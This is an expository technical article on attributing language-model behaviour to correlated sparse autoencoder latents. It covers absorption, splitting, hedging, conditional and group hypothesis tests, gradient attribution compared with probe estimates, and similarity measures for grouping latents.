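# Attributing behavior to one feature among many correlated sparse autoencoder latents

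## Sparse autoencoder latents and why several can stand for one concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of another network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs because the raw activity is very hard to read. Each unit of an SAE, called a latent, tends to fire on text with something recognizable in common, such as words that begin with S, so researchers can use latents to explain a model's behavior. Attributing the behavior to one latent is difficult when several fit the evidence about equally well, and the usual ways of training SAEs make such cases common. Geneticists face a similar problem. People inherit neighboring genetic variants together, so when a stretch of DNA is linked to a disease, any of several variants could be responsible. Geneticists have built statistical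 tools to deal with this.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes an activation vector, a long list of numbers, for each token at each layer. A common working assumption is that each property the model represents, called a feature, has its own direction in the space of these vectors, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present. Models seem to represent far more features than the vector has entries, so some of the directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a readout along one feature's direction therefore also picks up any overlapping feature present on the same input. But only a few features are present at a time, so a method that looks for sparse sums, meaning sums of only a few directions, may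 be able to separate the vector into its features.

Call the activation vector x. The SAE's encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a bias b, and applies a function σ that turns negative (and in some designs small) values into zero:

z = σ(Wx + b)

Each entry of z is the activation of one latent on that token, and most entries are zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' fixed decoder directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each scaled by its activation, plus a constant c:

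x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

An SAE is trained to keep the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², small while using few latents. Some SAEs do this with an L1 penalty, which adds λ(z₁ + z₂ + …) to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's weight. A TopK SAE instead keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a batch, averaging k per token, so some tokens get more latents than others. The average number of active latents per token is called L0. The dictionary, meaning all the latents of one SAE, often contains 16,000 or 65,000 of them even for a small model.

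### How one latent gets the credit

Researchers who want to know why a model does something usually start by ranking latents. They may rank them by how much more often each one fires when the behavior occurs, how well it lines up with a classifier for the concept, or an estimate of its contribution to the output. For example, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) estimates this contribution by multiplying a latent's activation by the slope of the model's loss along the latent's decoder direction. The researchers then read the texts on which the top latent fires most strongly and label it.

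A good label is weak evidence that a latent affects behavior because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. They also cite SAEs that scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. A claim about behavior therefore needs an intervention, usually ablation, in which researchers set the latent's activation to zero, run the rest of the model, and measure the change in the output. They normally add the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the output changes only because of the latent they removed.

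If the output changes, the latent mattered on those inputs. It may not matter on other inputs where the same concept is present, and another latent might have passed the same test.

### Why training favors splitting and absorption

The sparsity penalty applies to the latents active on a token, not to the total number of latents in the dictionary. This is the main reason several latents can stand for one concept.

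Martin-Linares and Ling give punctuation as an example. A dictionary could describe a comma with two active latents, one for punctuation in general and one for whatever is special about commas, or with a single comma latent whose direction contains both parts. The second description is sparser. If the dictionary has room, it can do the same for periods and question marks. Through this process, called splitting, training can end with three narrow latents and none for punctuation in general, even if the model acts on punctuation in general.

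In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proves in a simple setting that the L1 penalty favors this. For example, a feature "starts with S" could have direction s, and a feature for the word "short" could have direction t, where s and t are orthogonal unit vectors and t never appears without s. The relevant part of the activation vector is s on most S-words and s + t on "short". The dictionary a person would choose has one latent with direction s and one with direction t. Both fire at 1 on "short", so the penalty there is 2.

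In an alternative dictionary, the second latent's decoder direction is s + t, and the first latent's encoder direction is s − t. On an ordinary S-word, the first latent still fires at 1. On "short", its encoder computes 1 − 1 = 0, so it stays off, and the second latent alone supplies s + t. Both dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, but the penalty on "short" drops from 2 to 1.

The proof also covers the dictionaries in between. If a fraction δ of s moves into the second latent, the expected penalty is p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀, where p₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ is the probability that only the general one is. Increasing δ therefore lowers the penalty at rate p₁₁ without worsening reconstruction. With the firing rates of the study's toy model (25% of inputs for the general feature, 5% for the specific one), the expected penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ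 rises from 0 to 1.

This arithmetic slightly overstates the saving, because it lets the direction s + t be longer than 1, and many SAEs fix that length. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses unit-length directions instead. The sparsity penalty is then z₁ + z₂ for two separate latents and √(z₁² + z₂²) for one merged latent. For two features of size 1, that is 2 against 1.41, so merging still reduces the penalty, but by less. A TopK rule also favors merging, because "short" then takes up one slot of the budget instead of two, and the free slot can reduce the error somewhere else.

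Absorption does not require an exact hierarchy. Chanin and colleagues found what they call partial absorption when they let the specific feature appear without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent fired at 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when only the general feature was present.

### The latent for "short"

The same study looked for these effects in a real model, Google's small open Gemma-2-2B, using a task with known answers. Chanin and colleagues gave the model a few words with their first letters and asked for the first letter of another word. They applied SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model, at the position of that last word. For reference, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn one direction per letter from labeled examples. They measured the model's answer as the logit (the raw output score) of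 the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25.

In one SAE at layer 0, the letter L was split between latent 7112, for lowercase l, and latent 7657, for uppercase L. The researchers tested for splits by training a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and tracking its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. In a typical split like this one, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The researchers don't consider this kind of split much of a problem, since both latents are easy to find.

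Latent 6510 of an SAE at layer 3 looks like the latent for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on many S-words but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on that word instead, and its label would be the word "short" in its various spellings. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of 6510's. But it fires at about five times 6510's magnitude, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the activation vector.

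Ablating latent 1085 (setting it to zero) on that word had an effect above 6 on the logit measure, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When the S direction was first removed from latent 1085, ablating the remainder had no effect. So the model's answer depended on the "starts with S" component of a latent that nobody would have picked from its label.

If a researcher had already settled on latent 6510, ablating it on "short" would change nothing, because its activation was already zero. The researcher would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use "starts with S" on this word.

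Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low. It includes a case only if one latent has by far the largest ablation effect and the main latents are fully off, which leaves out partial absorption. It also stops at layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so ablation at the word has little effect.

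### Mixing in narrow and over-sparse dictionaries

Narrow dictionaries may absorb less than wide ones, but they have a different defect, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. In one of their toy settings, a second feature is present on 20% of the inputs that contain the first feature and on 10% of those that don't, and the dictionary is too narrow to give each feature its own latent. The latent for the first feature then includes some of the second feature's direction.

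A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the latent fires only on the first feature, both features have size 1, and there is no bias. Leaving out the second feature gives an expected squared error of 0.20 whenever the latent fires. Adding a fifth of the second direction every time lowers that error to 0.16, even though the reconstruction is then wrong on every input where the latent fires. In the experiment, this mixing occurred with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 but not with one of 0.1, and an SAE with enough latents for both features learned them correctly.

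Like width, L0 (the average number of latents active on an input) can do this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 correlated features, 11 of them present on an average input, and trained SAEs with one latent per feature but different values of L0. With L0 at 11, the SAE recovered the true features. With L0 at 5, every latent was a mixture of features, yet the SAE had a lower mean squared reconstruction error (2.73) than one with the true feature directions and the same L0 (4.88). In a smaller model, features that tended to occur together leaked into each other's latents with a positive sign, while those that tended to exclude each other leaked with a negative sign. Setting L0 too high also produced mixtures, though many latents still matched the true features.

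In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the signs that L0 is too low appeared below about 200, and small sets of latents did best as classifiers at around that value across more than 100 tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, and the one that contains latents 6510 and 1085 has an L0 of 59. Those SAEs can still be useful, since the best single latents in the first-letter study came from SAEs with an L0 between about 25 and 100, depending on the layer. The best value also differed from letter to letter. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others in the same dictionary.

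Mixing causes a different kind of attribution error from absorption. Ablating a mixed latent has a real effect, but that effect comes from several features, and the latent's label describes only one of them.

### How far better training helps

Matryoshka SAEs aim to reduce absorption by ordering the dictionary. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) add several reconstruction losses, each using only the latents from the start of the dictionary up to a different cutoff. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. If an early "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", the error of the reconstruction that uses only early latents would rise. In their toy model, a standard SAE's general latent turned off whenever a specific one was active, and the Matryoshka design avoided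 this.

The C2R penalty of Jin and colleagues targets latents with similar directions. For each latent, it finds the one with the closest decoder direction. It adds the lengths of the two latents' lists of activations over a whole batch (each length is the square root of the sum of squares) and multiplies the sum by the squared cosine similarity of their directions. If two latents share a direction, fire on different inputs, and each have a list of length 1, the penalty is 2 when they are separate but √2, about 1.41, when they are merged into one latent. The ordinary L1 penalty is the same in both cases because it sums activations separately for each input.

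Jin and colleagues compared four training methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five training runs each. OrtSAE, the third method in the table, directly penalizes similar decoder directions. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Training method | Absorption score | Latents per letter | Average similarity to closest latent | Fidelity of model output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
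| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 ± 0.07 | 0.333 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 ± 0.04 | 0.187 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 ± 0.02 | 0.104 | 0.9615 |
| C2R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 ± 0.02 | 0.099 | 0.9628 |

C2R cuts absorption by about two thirds, and the Matryoshka design cuts it by about four fifths. Jin and colleagues prefer their own method because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct less well, but the reconstruction gap in the last column is only about 0.003, which many users would accept. On the larger Llama-3-8B, the absorption scores were 0.147 for BatchTopK, 0.041 for C2R and 0.035 for Matryoshka. The evidence on splitting is much weaker, because the standard method already used only 1.10 latents per letter and the intervals overlap.

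None of the scores reaches zero. In a single-run comparison, doubling the weight of the C2R penalty lowered absorption from 0.059 to 0.043 but also lowered output fidelity from 0.963 to 0.952. Jin and colleagues also warn that the penalty may suppress real distinctions between features with similar directions. Martin-Linares and Ling note that the latents of Matryoshka SAEs can still be redundant or composite, and can differ between training runs. The absorption and splitting columns cover only first letters, so a dictionary that handles letters well may still divide up "complaint" or "apology" in ways that nobody has measured.

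### An invented example: the apologizing support model

In a made-up example, a company uses a language model to answer customer messages, and the model often apologizes. To find out why, a researcher trains an SAE on one of the model's layers and finds four latents of interest.

| Latent | Label | Decoder direction | When it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | delivery complaint | its own | on complaints about a delivery |
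| B | angry tone | its own, unlike A's | almost always together with A (correlation 0.95) |
| C | order number quoted | the same as A's | only when the message quotes an order number, and never together with A |
| D | mentions a weekday | its own | when the customer names a day of the week |

Latent A, "delivery complaint", ranks first, which suggests that it makes the model apologize, but B and C give opposite reasons to doubt this. D has no evident connection to apologies.

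A and B have different directions, but nearly every message that activates A also activates B, so a record of which messages drew an apology supports either latent as the cause almost equally. The few messages where only one fires could separate them, such as a polite note about a late parcel or a furious one about a refund. An intervention could also separate them, because removing A's direction leaves B's in place. C2R would not have prevented this ambiguity, because its weight is close to zero for latents with unlike directions, however often they fire together.

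A and C share a direction but fire on different inputs. C fires instead of A when there is an order number, much as latent 1085 fires instead of 6510 on "short", except that 1085 had only a component of the S direction, while C has all of A's. Their activations have a correlation slightly below zero, so a search for latents that fire along with A would never find C. Yet when either fires, it adds the same vector to the reconstruction, so the effect on the model's later layers doesn't depend on which latent the vector came from. The boundary between A and C is in the SAE's encoder, and the model itself may have nothing that corresponds to it.

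## Decide what it means for a latent to be responsible

The statement "latent A makes the model apologize" can express at least four claims, and latents A and B from the support example can satisfy some of them and fail others. Suppose the researcher collects 1,000 customer messages, excluding any that quote an order number so that latent C stays off. For simplicity, assume each latent is either on or off for a whole message. A and B are each on for 200 messages. They are on together for 192, which gives the correlation of 0.95, and each is on alone for 8.

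### Four claims about A and B

Let Xⱼ be the activation of latent j on a message and Y the outcome, here whether the model apologizes. Marginal association means that Xⱼ and Y vary together, and most of the usual ways of ranking latents test only this. Conditional association is the stricter claim that Xⱼ still helps predict Y when the activations of all the other latents, written X₋ⱼ, are already known.

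Claims about interventions are about how the model's output changes when a researcher edits its activations. Let H be the model's activation vectors on a message, F(H) a score for its output, such as the log-probability of an apology, and Δ(H) the edit. Ablating a latent subtracts its contribution from H, and steering adds a fixed multiple of its decoder direction. The latent has a single-latent effect if F(H + Δ(H)) − F(H) is nonzero on average. A group effect is the same average when the edit combines the changes for several latents.

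Which claims hold depends on how the model's later layers use the two directions. The table covers two invented models. One apologizes exactly when A's direction is present, whether or not B's is, and the other apologizes when either is present.

| Claim | Model that uses only A's direction | Model that uses either direction |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal association | true of A and B | true of A and B |
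| Conditional association | true of A only | true of A and B |
| Single-latent effect | ablating A removes all 200 apologies, ablating B removes none | ablating A removes 8 of 208 apologies, and so does ablating B |
| Group effect | ablating both removes all 200 | ablating both removes all 208 |

In the model that ignores B, latent B is on for 192 of the 200 messages that draw an apology and for only 8 of the other 800, so it correlates strongly with apologies. The only evidence in the collection that B isn't responsible is the 16 messages on which just one of the two latents is on.

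In the model that uses either direction, A and B together account for every apology, but ablating either one alone removes only about 4% of them. A researcher who tested the latents one at a time might therefore drop both from the list. A and C also need a joint claim, because C replaces A on messages with an order number.

Statisticians usually aim for conditional association. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines the target as the smallest set of variables such that, once these are known, all the others give no further information about Y. Marginal and conditional association coincide if the variables are independent of one another, but latents like A and B are far from independent. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (Chu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) says that variables found by conditional tests are not "guilty by association".

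### Exact copies and the group null hypothesis

A test of conditional association starts from the individual null hypothesis, which is that the latent adds nothing:

Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Rejecting this hypothesis supports the claim that latent j carries information no other latent carries.

The individual null hypothesis gives an unhelpful answer when two latents are exact copies. Suppose X₁ = X₂ on every input. Anyone who has X₂ already has X₁, so adding X₁ cannot change a prediction of Y:

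P(Y | X₁, X₂, the rest) = P(Y | X₂, the rest)

This equation is the individual null hypothesis for latent 1, so that hypothesis is true. By symmetry, the one for latent 2 is also true. This holds however Y depends on the latents. Even if the model apologizes exactly when the two copies are on, each copy is irrelevant given the other, and a perfect test would select neither. The smallest sufficient set of Candès and colleagues is also not unique in this case, because either latent alone is sufficient.

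The remedy is to test the copies together. Let G be the activations of all the latents in a group and R the activations of the latents outside it. The group null hypothesis is

G ⊥ Y | R

R contains no replacement for the two copies. If Y depends on their shared value once R is fixed, the group null hypothesis is false, and a test can detect that the pair matters.

Katsevich and Sabatti (2017), in *Multilayer Knockoff Filter*, prove that this problem cannot arise if every combination of the variables' possible values has some chance of occurring. In that case, a group is irrelevant exactly when each of its members is irrelevant. Exact copies violate the condition because one is never on without the other, and A and C violate it because they are never on together.

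TopK SAEs violate this condition by design. If exactly k latents are on for every token, the number of other latents that are on determines whether a given latent is on. It is on if that number is k − 1 and off if it is k. So if a researcher records only whether each latent is on for each token, every individual null hypothesis is true for any behavior. Recording the size of each activation avoids this extreme case, but researchers still cannot assume that a relevant group of latents has an individually relevant member.

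A and B are not exact copies, so their individual null hypotheses can differ, but only 16 messages distinguish them. Chu and colleagues explain that a relevant variable is harder to detect in a finite sample when it is strongly correlated with an irrelevant one, and that testing variables in groups can recover the lost power.

Findings about groups are less specific. As Gu and He (2024) point out in *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs*, rejecting a group null hypothesis doesn't show which members contribute, and many may contribute nothing. They propose an intermediate hypothesis, Xⱼ ⊥ Y | R, under which one member is independent of Y given only R, the latents outside its group. It is false for both of two relevant copies, so a test can report them. It is also false for B in the model that ignores B, because the test no longer holds A fixed. Rejecting it therefore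 amounts to claiming marginal association within the group. Statisticians can test all three hypotheses with knockoffs, synthetic variables that serve as controls.

### Why observed text does not determine the effect of an intervention

All of these hypotheses concern how latents and behavior vary across ordinary text. Researchers often also want to predict the effects of ablating or steering a latent. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that evidence from ordinary text does not, in general, determine these effects.

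They study the effect of an intervention as estimated from the gradient, ∇F(H), which lists how fast the output changes as each entry of the activation vectors changes. Multiplying each entry of the edit by the matching entry of the gradient, adding up, and averaging over prompts gives what they call the attribution:

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

For ablation, this is the activation-times-slope estimate that Martin-Linares and Ling use, with a minus sign and with the model's output in place of its loss. One backward pass per prompt supplies the gradient needed to estimate the effect of every latent in the dictionary, which takes much less compute than ablating thousands of latents in turn.

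Observing a model on text cannot replace the gradient, as an example with two prompts shows. Suppose the activation has two entries, (a, b). It is (0, 0) on the first prompt, where the output is 0, and (1, 0) on the second, where the output is 1. The function F = a + t·b fits both prompts for any number t, because b is zero on both. Steering by one unit along b changes the output by t, which could be large, zero or negative.

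The general proof works the same way. Let V be the set of directions that can be built from differences between the observed activation vectors, let h₀ be one of those vectors, and let ζ be any vector at right angles to V. Define a second response function:

F′(h) = F(h) + ζᵀ(h − h₀)

F and F′ agree on every observed prompt, so any correlation, probe or significance test computed from those prompts gives the same result for both. Their attributions differ by ūᵀζ, where ū is the average edit. Unless ū lies in V, the attribution can take any value, depending on the choice of ζ.

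How much this matters depends on the prompts. Guo and colleagues evaluated interventions on sets of at most 11 similar prompts, whose differences span at most 10 directions, and over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A larger, more varied set spans more directions. If it spanned the whole space, this proof would no longer apply, although a finite sample could still leave the effect poorly estimated. The proof also assumes nothing else is known about F, but anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient directly.

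### Where a probe and the gradient part ways

Some discovery methods only rank latents, so Guo and colleagues needed a way to turn an association into a predicted effect. They fit a linear probe, which predicts the output from how far the activation at the final token points along the latent's decoder direction. The probe's slope times the average change that an intervention makes to this score is the probe-implied change, ρ. They prove that its gap from the attribution has exactly three parts:

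ρ − α = s + c − e

The Stein residual, s, arises because curvature can make the slope of a line fitted across prompts differ from the average local slope. The omitted-variable term, c, comes from everything that varies with the latent's score in ordinary text but stays fixed when a researcher edits the latent. The edit-gradient covariance, e, is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts, so it is zero for steering by a fixed amount. Guo and colleagues give a small example of each, and the last column of the table comes from direct calculation.

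| Source of the gap | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe | Gradient | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1, equally often | h³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | two equal entries | the second entry | add 1 to the first entry | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit-gradient covariance | 0 or 2, equally often | h²/4 | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The omitted-variable example is another duplicate case. The two entries are equal on all ordinary text, so observing the model on such text can't show which one it uses. An intervention can, because editing the first entry has no effect. So two latents with identical activations can have different single-latent effects, provided their decoder directions differ.

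In the bottom row, the probe predicts the actual change exactly, while the gradient estimate is twice as large. When the two estimates disagree, only running the intervention shows which is closer.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues ran interventions on four pairs of a model and a public SAE. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, completing arithmetic and giving the last letter of a word. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts using FDFI, a statistical importance measure that allows for dependence between variables, and evaluated them on 1,755 other prompts. They fitted probes only among prompts with the same answer and length, because probes fitted on all the prompts together would mostly have distinguished answers and lengths.

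The table compares attributions with probe slopes when steering by one unit. It also shows how often each method predicted whether ablating one latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer.

| Model | Latents in the SAE | Median size of attribution relative to probe slope | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
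| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 131,072 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,768 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

Noise in the probe slopes does not explain the difference in size. In 20,000 simulations per model, with the true slope set equal to the attribution, the median ratio was always higher than the observed median.

The probe's sign score of 17% to 35% is below the 50% expected from guessing, but this doesn't mean that the probe points the wrong way. Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe makes that prediction whenever the latent is off at the final token. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected cases had a noticeable attribution but a probe-implied change of about zero, almost always because the latent didn't fire at that token. Probes that average over the whole prompt largely avoid this problem, but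 their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. The sign disagreement is therefore real, even if the headline comparison exaggerates it.

Gradient attribution also has limits, because it becomes less accurate as the steering step grows. For very small steps, the attribution matched the actual response almost perfectly, as expected. When the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, the attribution still had the correct sign in 93% to 98% of cases. At five times that size, the response differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 65% to 74% of the cases that FDFI had selected.

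For example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI ranked latent 102779 first among the 39 it selected for the language task, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating latent 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised the probability to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large, so this latent was suppressing the correct answer. On the paper's standardized scale, the gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

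Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required gradient selection to do better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is. Their broader comparison covered 28 combinations of model and task. They chose sets of up to ten latents, ablated each set on held-out prompts, and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. Sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations, and larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23. The average advantage over FDFI was too uncertain to rule out zero.

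The same example shows why a group effect needs its own evidence. For the prompt "Italy's most widely spoken language is", the researchers added up the gradient predictions for two sets of ten latents. The totals were +0.176 and +0.316, but ablating the sets produced changes of −0.142 and −0.066. Both sums had the wrong sign, even though the gradient predictions had been close to the measured effects for the single latents tested on that prompt.

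### "Reasoning" latents and a cause outside the candidate set

Conditional association can also mislead when the real explanation is missing from the list of variables. Chu and colleagues describe the variables it picks out as carrying "unique information among the features in the data", so the information is unique only relative to the features that were included. Suppose the support model apologizes because of something in the SAE's reconstruction error that accompanies delivery complaints. Latent A could then be the best available proxy for that missing cause. A test would correctly reject latent A's individual null hypothesis, yet ablating A would not stop any of the apologies. A credible set, the geneticists' list of likely causes among correlated candidates, has the same weakness if the cause is not a candidate.

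The missing variable can be words in the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines latents that appear to represent reasoning. Researchers usually find such latents by comparing written-out reasoning with ordinary text. But reasoning text contains characteristic words such as "wait" and "let", and a latent that fires on those words would separate the two kinds of text just as well.

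The study covered 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset across six models. For each combination, Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts and split them into 64-token pieces. They ranked the latents by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and kept the top 100.

They then found the tokens on which each candidate fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates by at least 0.2 standard deviations. That threshold is low, and each latent's score came from the most effective of several insertion methods. With a threshold of 0.8, the share was still 23% to 66% across the 14 main combinations.

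Some candidates did not respond to inserted tokens. For 248 of these, the researchers asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what the latent detected and write two kinds of counterexample. These were text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases that kept the reasoning but barely activated it. After up to ten rounds per latent, none of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

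This is strong evidence that separating reasoning text from web text does not establish what a latent represents, but weaker evidence that the models lack reasoning features. Because of absorption, a latent that captures the right feature elsewhere would still fail the paraphrase test if a more specific latent fired in its place on the reworded text. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents or mixed with cues in a single one.

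They also offer a reason why an SAE might favor cues. Suppose reasoning text always adds one fixed cue direction to the activation, plus a component of similar overall size that varies from text to text and is spread thinly over many directions. If the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, an L1 penalty of weight λ shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any coefficient smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.4, a cue of size 1 shrinks only to 0.8. If the varying component has typical size 1 and is spread over 100 directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.1, well below the cutoff of 0.2, and Ma and colleagues' bound implies that at most about 5% of its squared size survives. The candidate list may therefore include a clean latent for "wait" but none for the reasoning that comes with it.

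Steering can show that a latent affects a model's output without showing that its label is correct. In a small test, Ma and colleagues amplified each of the three top-ranked latents in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. At least two of these latents clearly affected the output at that strength, but the drop does not show that they represent reasoning, since a strong push along any of many directions could disrupt a model.

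To rule out a cue, a researcher can add it to the list of variables, for example by recording whether each text contains "wait". Inserting or removing the cue while keeping everything else fixed is more direct. For the four claims themselves, the evidence has to match the claim:

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal association | a correlation, difference in averages or single-latent classifier that holds up on new text | whether a correlated latent or a cue in the text explains the association |
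| Conditional association | rejection of the individual null hypothesis, or of the group null hypothesis if the claim is about a group | causes missing from the list of variables, and the effect of any intervention |
| Single-latent effect | ablation or steering of that latent, at the strength and on the kind of prompts named in the claim, with gradients to choose which latents to test | whether another latent can take its place, and whether its label is right |
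| Group effect | ablation or steering of all the members together | which members are necessary, and whether a smaller group would do |

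## Find which latents belong in one group

A claim about a group effect needs a rule for which latents belong in the group. In the support example, latents A and B fire on nearly the same messages but have different decoder directions, while A and C share a decoder direction but never fire together. A belongs with B if the rule compares when latents fire, and with C if it compares their decoder directions.

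### Three measures of similarity

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for three measures used to match latents between separately trained SAEs. The formulas apply equally to two latents in the same SAE.

Let x be the model's activation vector, zⱼ the activation of latent j on it, and dⱼ the latent's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. F(x) is now a list of outputs rather than a single score, for example the logits of all possible next tokens. Ablating latent j changes this list by

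eⱼ = F(x − zⱼdⱼ) − F(x)

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | dⱼᵀdₖ | the directions of the two latents |
| Activation similarity | E[zⱼzₖ] / √(E[zⱼ²] E[zₖ²]) | when and how strongly they fire |
| Causal similarity | E[eⱼᵀeₖ] / √(E‖eⱼ‖² E‖eₖ‖²) | how the outputs change when researchers ablate each one |

Each measure is a cosine, so 1 means identical up to scale. Decoder and causal similarity can be as low as −1, but activation similarity cannot fall below 0 because activations are never negative. Activation similarity is like ordinary correlation, but without subtracting the averages first. For A and B, activation similarity is 0.96 and the correlation is 0.95.

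Suvorikova and colleagues use two small examples to prove that decoder and activation similarity can vary independently, even if the SAE reconstructs every input perfectly. In the first, the activation vector is always a multiple of a single direction g. One latent is active for multiples up to 2 and the other for larger ones, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0, like A and C. In the second, the activation vector is always a multiple of g₁ + g₂, where g₁ and g₂ are at right angles. One latent supplies the g₁ part and the other supplies the g₂ part, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1, which is close to the case of A and B.

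### Causal similarity requires firing together

Causal similarity sounds like the right measure for claims about interventions, but it has a limitation that a simple case makes clear. Suppose the later layers respond linearly, so that adding a vector v to x changes the outputs by Jv, with the same matrix J for every input. Ablating latent j then changes the outputs by −zⱼJdⱼ, and Suvorikova and colleagues show that causal similarity splits into two factors:

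causal similarity = activation similarity × cos(Jdⱼ, Jdₖ)

The second factor, which we can call the effect cosine, compares the output changes from adding each direction to the same input. It does not depend on when the latents fire.

A and C have the same direction, so their effect cosine is 1. But their activation similarity is 0, so their causal similarity is 0 too. Their causal similarity is 0 even without the linear assumption, because at least one of the two latents is off on every input. Ablating a latent that is off changes nothing, so eⱼᵀeₖ is always zero. Causal similarity would therefore separate two latents that add the same vector to the reconstruction. Researchers should use the effect cosine to find out whether two latents do the same thing to the model.

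The effect cosine can also disagree with decoder similarity. If an apology depends only on the total amount of A's and B's directions, the two have an effect cosine of 1, although their directions may be at right angles. Latents with similar directions can also have opposite effects. For example, if two directions share a large component u and differ only in a small one, +0.1v in the first and −0.1v in the second, their decoder similarity is 0.98. If u has no effect on the outputs but v does, their effects are exactly opposite.

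With only one output and one prompt, the effect cosine is always 1 or −1, because it compares two single numbers. Researchers therefore need several outputs, or the same output on several prompts.

### The arithmetic of splitting and absorption

Geneticists can often group variants by correlation, because their data cannot separate variants that people inherit together. Grouping a dictionary's latents by correlation would put A with B, but it would fail on latents that come from splitting.

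Suppose a concept divides into pieces that never overlap, and each piece fires on a fraction p of inputs. If every latent is either on or off, the correlation between two pieces is

(0 − p²) / (p(1 − p)) = −p / (1 − p)

For p = 5%, the correlation is −0.05/0.95, or about −0.05, even though the directions are identical. It could reach −0.5 only if each piece fired on a third of all inputs, far more often than a typical latent does, so taking the absolute value doesn't help. A set containing both pieces would also fail the purity check that geneticists apply to credible sets, because that check requires every pair to be strongly correlated.

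Absorption can reverse the sign of the correlation between two latents. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, a general feature is present on 25% of inputs, and a specific feature is present on 5%, all of which also contain the general feature. If each feature has its own latent, their correlation is 0.40. After full absorption, the general latent fires on only the remaining 20% of inputs and the absorbing latent fires on the 5%, so they never fire together and their correlation is −0.11.

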